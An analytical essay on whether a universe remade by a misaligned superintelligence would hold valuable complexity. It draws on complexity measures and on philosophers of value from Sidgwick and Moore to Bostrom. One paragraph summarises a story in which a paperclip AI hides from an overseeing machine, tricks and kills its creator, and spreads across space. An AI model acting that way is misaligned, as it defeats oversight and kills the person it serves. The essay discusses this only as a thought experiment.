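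*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) explains that the two measures nearly agree on typical outcomes of any process a computer can simulate. Both are highest for noise, so neither measures what people find interesting. *Complexity in the Universe* (Bennett, 1994) notes that organised things such as genomes contain less information, in this sense, than random strings of the same length, because a genome has to describe a creature that can live.

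Effective complexity is an attempt to leave the randomness out. Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2003) define it as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made this exact. They treat an explanation E as a random process that could typically have produced the thing, and add up

K(E) + H(E)

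where K(E) is the length of the explanation and H(E) is the entropy it leaves. Among the explanations with nearly the smallest total, they take the shortest, and its length is the effective complexity. They prove that nearly all random strings of n bits score only about log₂ n, which is 40 bits for our trillion bits of noise. "A trillion coin tosses" explains everything about the noise that has an explanation.

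The score depends partly on the observer. Ay and colleagues let a scientist require the explanation to account for a particular feature, such as the value of a physical constant, and this can raise the score. The score also has a problem that Aaronson and colleagues describe for a closely related measure called sophistication. Anything produced by a short program with some randomness almost certainly scores low, because "a typical output of this program" covers its regularities. If our universe has simple laws and had a simple beginning, living worlds would score low too. Limiting the computing time a description may use removes this problem, because computing a giraffe from the Big Bang would take too long.

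Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, measured complexity by computing time. His measure, logical depth, is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce a thing from a description close to the shortest possible. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) calls a thing d-deep, with s bits of significance, if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it has to be. Noise is shallow because a program that just prints it runs quickly and is about as short as any other. Old rocks are shallow if a computer can rapidly simulate their long but uneventful past. Living things are deep because any program that produced them quickly would have to assume a great deal that evolution explains.

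The depth of a universe of paperclips is harder to judge, because by Bennett's reasoning a single paperclip might be nearly as deep as an office block. At the conference where he presented the 1994 paper, he showed the audience a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside the hotel. He said it was so implausible except as a by-product of evolution that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. Asked to compare it with the Alhambra, he thought the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much".

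That seems to overstate how deep a paperclip is, since a program can describe a bent wire in a few hundred bits without mentioning beer, offices or evolution. A squiggle could be deeper. Suppose its design takes 10,000 bits to write out, but was found by a search that takes 1,000 bits to describe and a billion years to run. If there is no shortcut, every fast program for the squiggle is about 9,000 bits longer than the shortest one, so the squiggle is very deep. Making more squiggles would add little depth. Bennett points out that a flask full of bacteria is only slightly deeper than the one bacterium that started it.

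| | Identical paperclips | Random noise | Living worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Very low | Highest | In between |
| Entropy, at the visible scale | Very low | Highest | In between |
| Effective complexity | Low | Almost none | High, if computing time is limited |
| Logical depth | Depends on how hard the design was to find | Almost none | High |

### Goals, means and products

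Tim Tyler, who argued that boredom is useful to any agent, also objected to calling a paperclip maximizer's future dull. He couldn't see how the word could apply if the AI mastered nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, space travel and fusion, and learned to dismantle planets and farm stars.

Tyler is right that a simple goal can require very complicated means. The chess computer Deep Blue's aim fits in a sentence, but its scoring rule had about 8,000 features. A paperclip maximizer would need far more complicated means, because matter, distance and rivals are difficult to deal with whatever an agent wants.

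But Yudkowsky's description of tiling refers to the product, and a factory much more complicated than a paperclip can still make identical paperclips. A complicated goal doesn't guarantee a complicated universe either. The AI that wants copies of one string of ten billion random digits has a goal that would fill thousands of books, but it would make the same string everywhere. And a short goal, such as "make as many different kinds of thing as possible", can lead to an enormously varied product.

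The short story *The Last Paperclip* presses Tyler's point. Its author wanted to make the best case that any superintelligence would satisfy someone who asked only that it be interesting. Jon, a recluse living inside a comet, drops the pages of his manifesto and tells an AI to make paperclips, but leaves out the line of code that would have given it human values. The AI hides from the benevolent machine that governs the solar system, tricks Jon into leaving, kills him, and starts a war that lasts for the rest of its existence. It sends probes in every direction at nearly the speed of light. Some explore, some fight, some stop the clouds of paperclips from collapsing into stars, and most fuse hydrogen into lithium to make more clips. Distant parts of the AI disagree about the best probe design and occasionally go to war over it.

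The story convinced one reader that any AI working on the scale of galaxies would be far from boring. It does show how much could happen on the way to a pointless end, but much of what makes it interesting doesn't come from the goal. The AI has an equally powerful enemy and meets a trillion alien species. The probes tell each other stories, have friends and feel joy, none of which a machine needs to bend wire. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had meant that such a universe wouldn't interest anyone inside it, which is a question about minds that measuring complexity can't settle.

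### How long the machinery would last

In the story, the probes eventually run out of other materials, so whenever two of them meet, the one that has made more paperclips turns the other into paperclips. The survivors wait beside a black hole for the energy that leaks out of it, and the last probe counts as it takes itself apart.

The ending follows from a rule that counts only how many clips the AI makes. Yudkowsky's original rule also gives a point for every second that each clip lasts, so an AI following it would have reason to keep some guards and repair machines as long as they saved more clips than could be made from their metal. It would stop doing research much sooner, once another test would use more resources than it was likely to gain. Its defences could stay complicated while it had rivals.

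A reader of the story expected natural selection to take over once the probes began dismantling each other. Probes that preferred surviving to making paperclips would kill the rest, the reader thought, and a new cycle of life would begin. Another replied that evolution doesn't produce novelty automatically, and that when programmers try to recreate it in computers, it often stalls or repeats itself. There might also be too few generations for evolution to happen. If every probe sent out a thousand copies, four generations could reach the 20 billion or so galaxies within range, and four more could reach every star in them. Evolution seems more likely among probes that spend a very long time competing for scraps, as they do at the end of the story, but even then good error-checking could prevent it.

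This rise and fall of complexity resembles what happens when cream mixes into coffee. The physicist Sean Carroll had asked why physical systems seem to get more interesting and then less so, while their entropy only increases. Aaronson sketched an answer in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, and he, Carroll and Ouellette then tested the idea on a simulated cup. They started with cream in the top half of a grid and coffee in the bottom half, and repeatedly swapped neighbouring cream and coffee particles. To measure complexity, they blurred the picture, rounded each spot to one of a few shades, and compressed the file. The file was small when the cup had two neat layers, grew as the liquids mixed, and shrank when everything was the same brown. They estimated entropy by compressing the unblurred picture, and that file kept growing.

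A few days after the paper appeared, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error in its experiment. In a blog post also called *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson explained that an existing theorem rules out much complexity in this particular cup, and that the bump in the data probably came from rounding at the borders between shades. He still thinks the general idea is sound, but particles that only wander and bump into each other don't produce enough complexity. A cup with long tendrils of cream might produce more.

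In *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, Ruijgrok (2026) found a rise and fall in a simpler, one-dimensional cup. The simulation sorted 20 layers into 12 shades and counted the runs of layers with the same shade. The count rose from 2 to 12, then fell to 1. But twelve shades in order from light to dark form a smooth gradient, which a short equation describes at every moment, so this cup's Kolmogorov complexity stays low too.

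So the coffee illustrates the pattern better than it proves it, and the comparison with an AI is loose in other ways. Coffee becomes uniform because random motion destroys its structure, whereas a paperclip universe would become uniform because the AI had finished its work, and it would end up orderly instead of mixed. Fully mixed coffee is also logically shallow because it has lost the evidence of its past, while a hard-to-find squiggle would preserve some evidence of the search that found it. Another difference is that an AI can decide how long the complicated stage lasts.

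Physics would eventually end that stage. Aaronson and colleagues put the heat death of the universe, after the last black holes have evaporated, about 10¹⁰⁰ years away. If all the AI's exploring, fighting and building took a trillion years, it would fill one part in 10⁸⁸ of that time. But a trillion years is also about 250 times as long as life has existed on Earth, so someone who cares about the total amount of complexity rather than how things end could reasonably side with Tyler.

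### One goal and a hundred

Suppose an AI with one goal makes a product whose design takes a million bits to describe, and an AI with a hundred goals makes a hundred unrelated products whose designs take a million bits each. Both AIs also use the same reactors, probes, weapons and other technology, whose designs take a trillion bits. With these invented figures, the hundred product designs take a hundred million bits in total, or 0.01% of what the shared technology takes.

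| | One goal | A hundred goals |
|---|---|---|
| Designs of the products | 1 million bits | 100 million bits |
| Designs of products and machinery together | About 1 trillion bits | 0.01% more |
| Extra description if the products are shuffled | None | Up to 6.6 bits per item |
| Logical depth of the products | That of the design | Between that of the deepest design and about a hundred times as much |

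The hundred goals raise the effective complexity of what is left at the end a hundredfold. The hundred designs together contain about a hundred million bits. Bennett estimated that two cells from the same animal or plant share at least roughly that much information just because they inherited the same evolutionary accidents. If the hundred products were paperclips of slightly different sizes, the increase would be tiny, since each extra design would take only a few bits to specify.

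While the AIs are still at work, the number of goals makes almost no difference to their machinery. The one-goal AI and the hundred-goal AI both need to cross space, collect energy and defend themselves, and the hundred-goal AI needs only a few extra production lines.

Shuffling can greatly increase Kolmogorov complexity and entropy. If the hundred products were equally common and in random order, specifying which one came next would take log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per item. For 10⁴⁰ items, that adds up to far more information than all the designs contain. If one product made up 99 per cent of the total and the others shared the rest, which is closer to what unequal goals tend to produce, it would take only about 0.15 bits per item. Effective complexity excludes nearly all of this information, because "a random mixture in these proportions" is a short description. Most people also wouldn't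 find a collection of objects more interesting after it had been shuffled.

Logical depth depends on how the computer works. Bennett says that a machine able to run many processes at once can simulate a civilization's by-products without taking any longer. On such a machine, finding a hundred designs takes only as long as the slowest search. A machine that did one thing at a time might need up to a hundred times as long, but less if the searches shared much of their work.

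The content of an AI's goals can easily matter more than their number. If an AI's only goal were to build copies of one working city, and the city's plan took a trillion bits to describe, its products would have ten thousand times the effective complexity of the hundred-goal AI's. An AI whose only goal was to make new kinds of things could keep adding designs until it ran out of matter.

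## Whether complexity is good in itself

People who hope that an AI would leave an interesting universe differ on why that would matter. In the discussion under *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, a commenter asked why it would matter whether interesting things happened once no humans were left to find them interesting. Udell answered that by "interesting" he meant at least slightly valuable by human standards, and that beings somewhat like us might carry our values into the future. The commenter thought this was fair, but had met people who believed that interesting things are better than dull ones even if nothing sentient ever takes an interest in them.

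Someone who says that complexity is good could be making any of these claims:

- Complexity is good even if there are no minds at all.
- Complexity is good as long as there are minds, however unlike ours their goals are.
- Complexity is good only as part of lives that we could recognise as worthwhile.

A misaligned superintelligence could most easily create something good if complexity is good even where there are no minds, since it would then only have to build something intricate. Philosophers have debated closely related claims for more than a century.

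### Two worlds that nobody sees

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could find nothing that was good apart from its relation to "some consciousness or feeling". In *The Methods of Ethics*, he wrote that people call mountains beautiful, but nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human could ever contemplate. He thought that people who saw the alternatives clearly would seek beauty and knowledge only for the sake of happiness or the excellence of human lives, though he accepted that an artist may work without thinking of the audience and a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. He did not consider aliens, because nobody could yet study our effects on them scientifically.

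The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore quoted this passage to reject it. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. If nothing better were attainable, he said, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

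Many people will agree with Moore, but his example supports the value of beauty better than the value of complexity. His heap of filth contains everything people find most disgusting, so it could be full of bacteria and as chemically complicated as any forest. If the two worlds are equally complex and one is better, something other than complexity must make it better. Preferring the beautiful world also doesn't show that it is good, since the filthy one may merely be bad. Comparing the beautiful world with an empty one would be a fairer test, but the answer is less obvious.

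It's also hard to imagine a beautiful world that nobody sees, as Moore asks, because anyone who pictures it is looking at it in imagination and enjoying the view. Moore's definition of beauty also refers to minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), he defined beauty as whatever it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration, so calling an unseen world beautiful means that it would be good for somebody to admire it.

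Moore gave up the idea in stages. Later in *Principia Ethica* he wrote that beauty on its own has little value and may have none. In his 1912 book *Ethics*, he said that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942 he held, "as I did not when I wrote Principia", that a state of affairs can be good only if somebody is having an experience (both later views are quoted in Lamb's *The Last Man*, 2018). Moore's change of mind is not itself an argument against the idea, but it weakens his original case, which rested on what seemed right to him on reflection.

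### What a whole can be worth

Moore never gave up his principle of organic unities, which he set out in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of the same book. It holds that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the value of a two-part whole as

a + b + c

where a and b are what the parts are worth on their own, and c is the additional value of the whole. Suppose that a beautiful valley nobody sees is worth 1, and that admiring an imaginary valley is worth 5. If somebody admires a real valley, the whole might be worth 100, in which case c is 94. The valley itself is still worth only 1, because Moore insisted that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it.

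This is one way to describe what goes wrong when an AI builds pleasure circuits and discovery machines separately but never builds a scientist, and so gets a and b without c.

The principle leaves open whether complexity without minds is good. Moore thought that things with no value of their own might form a whole of great value, so worthless gears and springs could in theory make a valuable clock. But he added that such a whole might have negative value instead, and we can't use the principle to work out which wholes are good.

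The American philosopher Robert Nozick did offer a guide in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He proposed that things have value largely to the degree that they unify diverse material. He called this property organic unity, though Moore had used "organic" only for the way values add up. Nozick's evidence was how people rank things. They admire paintings that bring varied shapes, colours and themes together. They prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's, which explains fewer kinds of data, and they value a human above a worm. Nozick allowed that other things, such as pleasure, could be good too. A blog essay, *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021), explains and criticises his proposal.

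Nozick's standard sensibly assigns little value to a stack of identical paperclips, which lacks diversity, or to random noise, which lacks unity. Both also have low effective complexity. It's less clear that the standard favours an AI with many goals. A hundred unrelated products scattered through space are diverse, but nothing unifies them. A paperclip maximizer's mines, probes and reactors are also diverse, and they all work together towards one end. Giving the AI more goals would make its products more varied but could make the whole less unified.

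*The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* argues that Nozick never defines organic unity precisely and gives little evidence that people's rankings follow it. Its author prefers films with simple stories, and rejects the idea that some human lives are worth more than others, although people presumably differ in their degree of organic unity. He finds it obvious that pleasure is good, but not at all obvious that organic unity is. People's rankings of paintings and theories are also poor evidence of what either would be worth in a universe without minds, because people look at paintings and use theories.

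### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth killing every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley thought this was wrong even though it harmed no other person. He used the case to attack a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish unless they harm others or irreparably harm themselves. As Lamb puts the argument, the principle would permit what the last man does, but what he does is wrong, so the principle is false.

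Routley added a larger group of last people to answer the suspicion that the only thing wrong with the last man is that he enjoys destruction. These people know that radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely kill the wild animals and replace the forests with plantations and quarries, perhaps to meet reasonable needs. Routley thought they behave badly too. A superintelligence that dug up the forests for raw materials after the last human died would be doing much the same thing.

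Lamb points out that Routley's paper never mentions intrinsic value. At most, the last man example shows that one principle permits too much. Concluding that a living world with nobody to see it is better than a dead one takes an extra step, of the kind Moore took. The example also doesn't cleanly test complexity without minds, because many animals have experiences. Somebody could object to killing the animals simply because they would have enjoyed the rest of their lives.

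Works of art make a cleaner case. Routley's colleague Stanley Benn imagined that everyone was certain to die next Christmas Day. He thought anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works were to be destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this feeling. Another philosopher, Don Mannison, objected that a survey could show how people respond to such cases but not which response is right. In his view, there are no values in a world without anyone to value things.

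However, critics can't establish that view by definition. Routley and Routley argue in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that people already understand the word "value", and that ordinary usage doesn't restrict it to human concerns. Anyone who defines it that way is making a claim about what has value, and others can reject that claim. This reply is fair, but it only keeps the question open.

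Baum and Owe (2022), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, tested the intuition with more ordinary objects. They imagine that the universe is about to be destroyed, and that people can save three household objects in an indestructible capsule that nobody will ever open. Baum and Owe would rather save a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. They think each additional cup adds less value than the one before.

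This preference for variety could come from sentiment about the last relics of civilization. To rule this out, they replace the objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", known only to be different from one another, and let chance decide what goes into the capsule. They would still hope for one of each. They conclude that variety can be good in itself, but may be a weak good compared with others.

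They also imagine a box that maximises the variety of whatever is put in it and changes nothing else, and ask whether it would be good to put the Milky Way inside. They partly suspect that too much variety would be as unattractive as too little, just as a painting can be too messy or too plain. But they think this feeling may reflect the limits of human minds, and they lean towards putting the galaxy in. Nozick's answer would presumably depend on whether the galaxy's contents still formed a unified whole.

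In all these cases, people are choosing between options that are otherwise equal, so they give up nothing by preferring a cup, a ball and a shoe. Moore thought we should pursue beauty for its own sake only when we could not achieve a greater good. A lifeless universe of endless variety could be better than a lifeless universe of paperclips and still be much worse than one small planet of happy people.

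### Clocks, discoverers and dust-sorters

Three imagined universes make the claims about complexity easier to compare. The first contains a vast number of intricate clocks, no two alike, and no minds. The second contains machines that prove theorems, map galaxies and correct each other's mistakes, but have no experiences. The third contains conscious aliens who have built an elaborate civilization around sorting dust into heaps with a prime number of specks.

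| What complexity needs in order to be good | Clocks | Unfeeling discoverers | Conscious dust-sorters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Good | Good | Good |
| Minds, whatever their goals | No value | Depends on what counts as a mind | Good |
| Lives we could recognise as worthwhile | No value | No value | Depends on how the aliens live |

Even if the clocks are good, they may not be better than what they replaced. Lifeless planets already have storms, crystals, canyons and rings. If unseen complexity has value, these had value before the AI took them apart, and the clocks are an improvement only if they are worth more. Many people would find that hard to judge, for example when comparing a trillion clocks with Saturn.

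The discoverers are close to one of Yudkowsky's missing-piece cases, the mind that values everything humans do except experience. Sidgwick said that knowledge can exist only in minds, and by 1942 Moore would have found nothing good here because nobody is having an experience. Philosophers usually base their accounts of who matters morally on healthy human adults, who both think about themselves and have experiences. Those accounts are little help with a machine that can do only one of these. It's hard to say what such a machine loses when its plans fail if it can't enjoy success or mind failure, although failing might seem to be a way of faring badly.

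The dust-sorters have the strongest case. Their aim is pointless to us, but their lives might include friendship, pride and absorbing work. Humans spend happy years on chess problems and stamp collections, which would look just as pointless to the aliens. People who think a good universe needs only minds of some kind and people who think it needs worthwhile lives could therefore agree that this universe is good.

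They would disagree if the aliens were miserable or cruel. A species that staged elaborate tortures might make the universe more complicated, but hardly better, so the existence of some kind of mind isn't enough. Moore's principles cover some of these cases, since he held that loving something good is itself good and that loving something evil, as a sadist does, is evil. Dust heaps are neither good nor evil, so his principles don't settle the value of loving them.

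The AI might also be one of the strange minds. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would feel anything. If it did, and took delight in its clocks, the universe of clocks would contain a mind admiring real objects, which is close to Moore's account of a valuable whole. There would still be disagreement about whether the clocks deserved the admiration.

### Whose standard is it?

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that people who try to judge the future impartially still use their own values without noticing. Somebody who would welcome a strange and wonderful universe has a standard for what is wonderful, and that standard is in human brains because of how humans evolved. Calling a change an improvement requires a criterion of what is better, and a paperclip maximizer doesn't share ours.

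But a standard that humans hold needn't be about humans. People invented the metre, yet the height of Everest doesn't depend on people. Similarly, a person can prefer intricate things that have nothing to do with humans. Moore went further and thought goodness was an objective property that people could recognise. The philosopher Karen Green, writing on environmental ethics, mentions standard objections to this, including that it's implausible that humans have a special faculty for detecting value. But the point about standards doesn't depend on Moore's theory, because a person can care about a forest for its own sake while accepting that the caring happens in a human brain.

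Yudkowsky could grant all this, since he wants a future that a cosmopolitan would welcome. He could still argue that a misaligned AI isn't trying to meet whatever standard we use, so it will succeed only by luck or because the standard is easy to meet. If intricacy is enough, an AI that builds on the scale of galaxies will almost certainly succeed, because it will need intricate machinery. It is much less likely to create conscious beings with good lives. Intricacy is therefore the standard a misaligned AI is most likely to meet, but it also has the weakest support, and even its defenders think that unseen complexity is worth little.

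Hanson read the whole argument and still disagreed. He asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been "terribly lucky" to produce human-like values rather than others. It seems odd that the one technological species we know of should have worthwhile values if they are extremely rare, and if they aren't so rare, something else might have them too.

Yudkowsky replied that no luck was involved, because we judge the path evolution took by the values it gave us. One reader distinguished between a species evolving a particular set of values and then approving of them. The exact set may have been very improbable, but the approval was nearly certain. Similarly, a child born in Lisbon needn't be surprised that her neighbours speak the language she understands, because she learned it from them.

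That removes the appearance of luck, but not all of Hanson's doubt. If Yudkowsky's rough odds for evolved aliens are right, values we would recognise may be fairly common among evolved species. That gives less reason for hope about a single AI that got its goals in a training run, because it would lack the history that shaped human values.

### Whether copies count

Suppose an AI filled space with happy lives that were all identical, down to the last thought. That universe could be wonderful or nearly worthless, depending on how much value each extra copy adds.

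If two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there might not be a second experience to value. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, distinguishes two views of this case. What he calls Duplication holds that there are two experiences that are exactly alike, while Unification holds that there is only one, occurring in two places.

Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would do no harm, since the copy would add no pain. Torturing somebody would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already existed somewhere. And the universe may well be infinite, in which case random processes will have produced every possible human brain state somewhere far away. Unification would then imply that nobody could cause any new pain or pleasure, and that trying to prevent suffering would be pointless.

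Unification would also undermine science. We measure the background radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get 3.1 by mistake, but we can trust our reading because the great majority get it right. If identical experiences counted as one, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 would exist only once. The mistaken experiences would then be as common as the correct ones, so our reading would be no evidence of the true temperature.

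Arnold Zuboff, the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found, imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces until each brain is where the other was. Zuboff reasoned that if you were one of these brains, no single swap would move you, yet you would finish at the other end, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whoever they belonged to. Bostrom's arguments are convincing, but they mainly show how much we would have to give up if Unification were true.

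Counting minds can be difficult. Bostrom imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wire. If an engineer splits every wire and component lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, there are two computers, and by Bostrom's reasoning two minds, with the same amount of copper as before. An AI whose goal was to create as many happy minds as possible could keep splitting computers this way until the wires were too thin to work.

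A short LessWrong discussion, *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life*, accepts that two copies of a mind would have two experiences, but doesn't take this to settle whether two are better than one. The case of pain suggests that copies count in full, since each suffers as much as it would alone. Each happy copy likewise enjoys its life as much as it would alone, and none gets bored, because each lives its life only once. That makes them better off than Yudkowsky's mind that replays a single experience forever, at least if the life they share is varied.

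The opposing intuition is that a trillion identical lives would be a waste of a universe. Baum and Owe feel this way even about identical cups. They are much less sure that variety is better when the things are bad. They tentatively think that if the capsule had to hold three people in excruciating pain, it would be better for all three to have the same kind of pain.

It would be awkward to discount copies of happiness but not copies of pain. Suppose a life with 10 units of happiness and 1 of pain is worth 9, and the happiness in each further copy counts for only a twentieth as much, while the pain counts in full. Each copy then adds half a unit of happiness and a whole unit of pain, so twenty of these very good lives have a negative total value. Anyone who discounts copies has to discount the suffering in them too, or accept that creating many happy people can be terrible.

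The number of goals an AI has matters more on some views about the value of copies than on others. Suppose an AI makes 10⁴⁰ objects, either all of one kind or divided equally among a hundred kinds, and the first object of each kind is worth 1.

| What each further copy adds | One kind | A hundred kinds |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the original | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| A half for the second, a third for the third, and so on | 93 | 8,800 |
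| Half as much as the copy before | 2 | 200 |
| Nothing | 1 | 100 |

If copies count in full, it makes no difference whether the AI has one goal or a hundred equally good ones. The outcome's value depends on whether the things it makes are worth anything, so a single good life copied 10⁴⁰ times would be better than any variety of clocks. If copies count for little, a hundred goals are nearly a hundred times as good as one. The AI wouldn't have to divide its resources evenly to get most of this benefit. In the second row of the table, if one kind made up 99 per cent of the objects and the others shared the rest, the total would fall only from 8,800 to about 8,400.

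Even this best case for an AI with many goals yields very little value. The same matter could have held 10⁴⁰ different things, worth 10⁴⁰ in total. Compared with that, both 8,800 and 93 are practically zero. If the first object of each kind is worth nothing, as Sidgwick would say of unseen clocks, every number in the table is zero.

Bostrom's point about an infinite universe is also a problem for people who think only new kinds of thing add value. If every possible arrangement of matter already exists somewhere, nothing the AI builds will be new. They could reply that only variety within some region matters, such as the galaxies the AI can reach, but they would then have to explain why a clock is more valuable when the nearest one like it is very far away.
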